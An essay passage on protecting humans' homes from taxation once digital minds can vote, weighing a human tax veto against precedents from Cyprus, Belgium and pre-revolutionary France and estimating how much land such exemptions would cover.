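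Giving humans a veto over tax law would avoid the need to foresee every kind of tax, and digital minds could not dilute it by copying themselves. Cyprus's 1960 constitution created a similar veto by requiring separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for any tax law, although Turkish Cypriots were about 18 per cent of the population. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members blocked the renewal of income tax to put pressure on the majority in other disputes. In 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed abolishing the veto, fighting broke out, and the shared government collapsed. In 1964 the Supreme Court accepted that necessity could justify laws passed without the Turkish Cypriot members.

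Belgium has had more success since 1970 with a rule requiring certain laws to win a majority in each language group. But its smaller group is about 40 per cent of the population, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary taxes. A veto for humans would probably be safest if it covered only taxes on their homes and basic living costs, so that they couldn't use it to stop the whole government.

All of these safeguards would give lasting privileges to people who were born into one group, owned much of the land and did little of the work. French nobles were in a similar position before 1789. They mostly escaped the *taille*, the main direct tax, while peasants paid it, and resentment of such privileges helped bring about the revolution that abolished those privileges. Henry George would have objected to any permanent exemption for land, and digital minds with moral standing could fairly ask why they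 should pay for it.

The objection is much stronger against protecting everything humans own than against protecting a modest home. If 10 billion humans lived in households of four and each household had a tenth of a hectare, their plots would cover about 1.7 per cent of the world's land. Some of those plots would be in valuable places, so the exemption might have to let the state move a family to an equally good home elsewhere. Protecting the farmland and pasture that feed them, at today's 0.6 hectares a person, would take about 40 per cent of the world's land.

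Lawmakers could also limit the protection to humans alive when digital minds first get the vote. That would avoid creating a hereditary class, and voters might find a promise with an end date easier to keep. Children born later would inherit homes that the government could tax like any other land.
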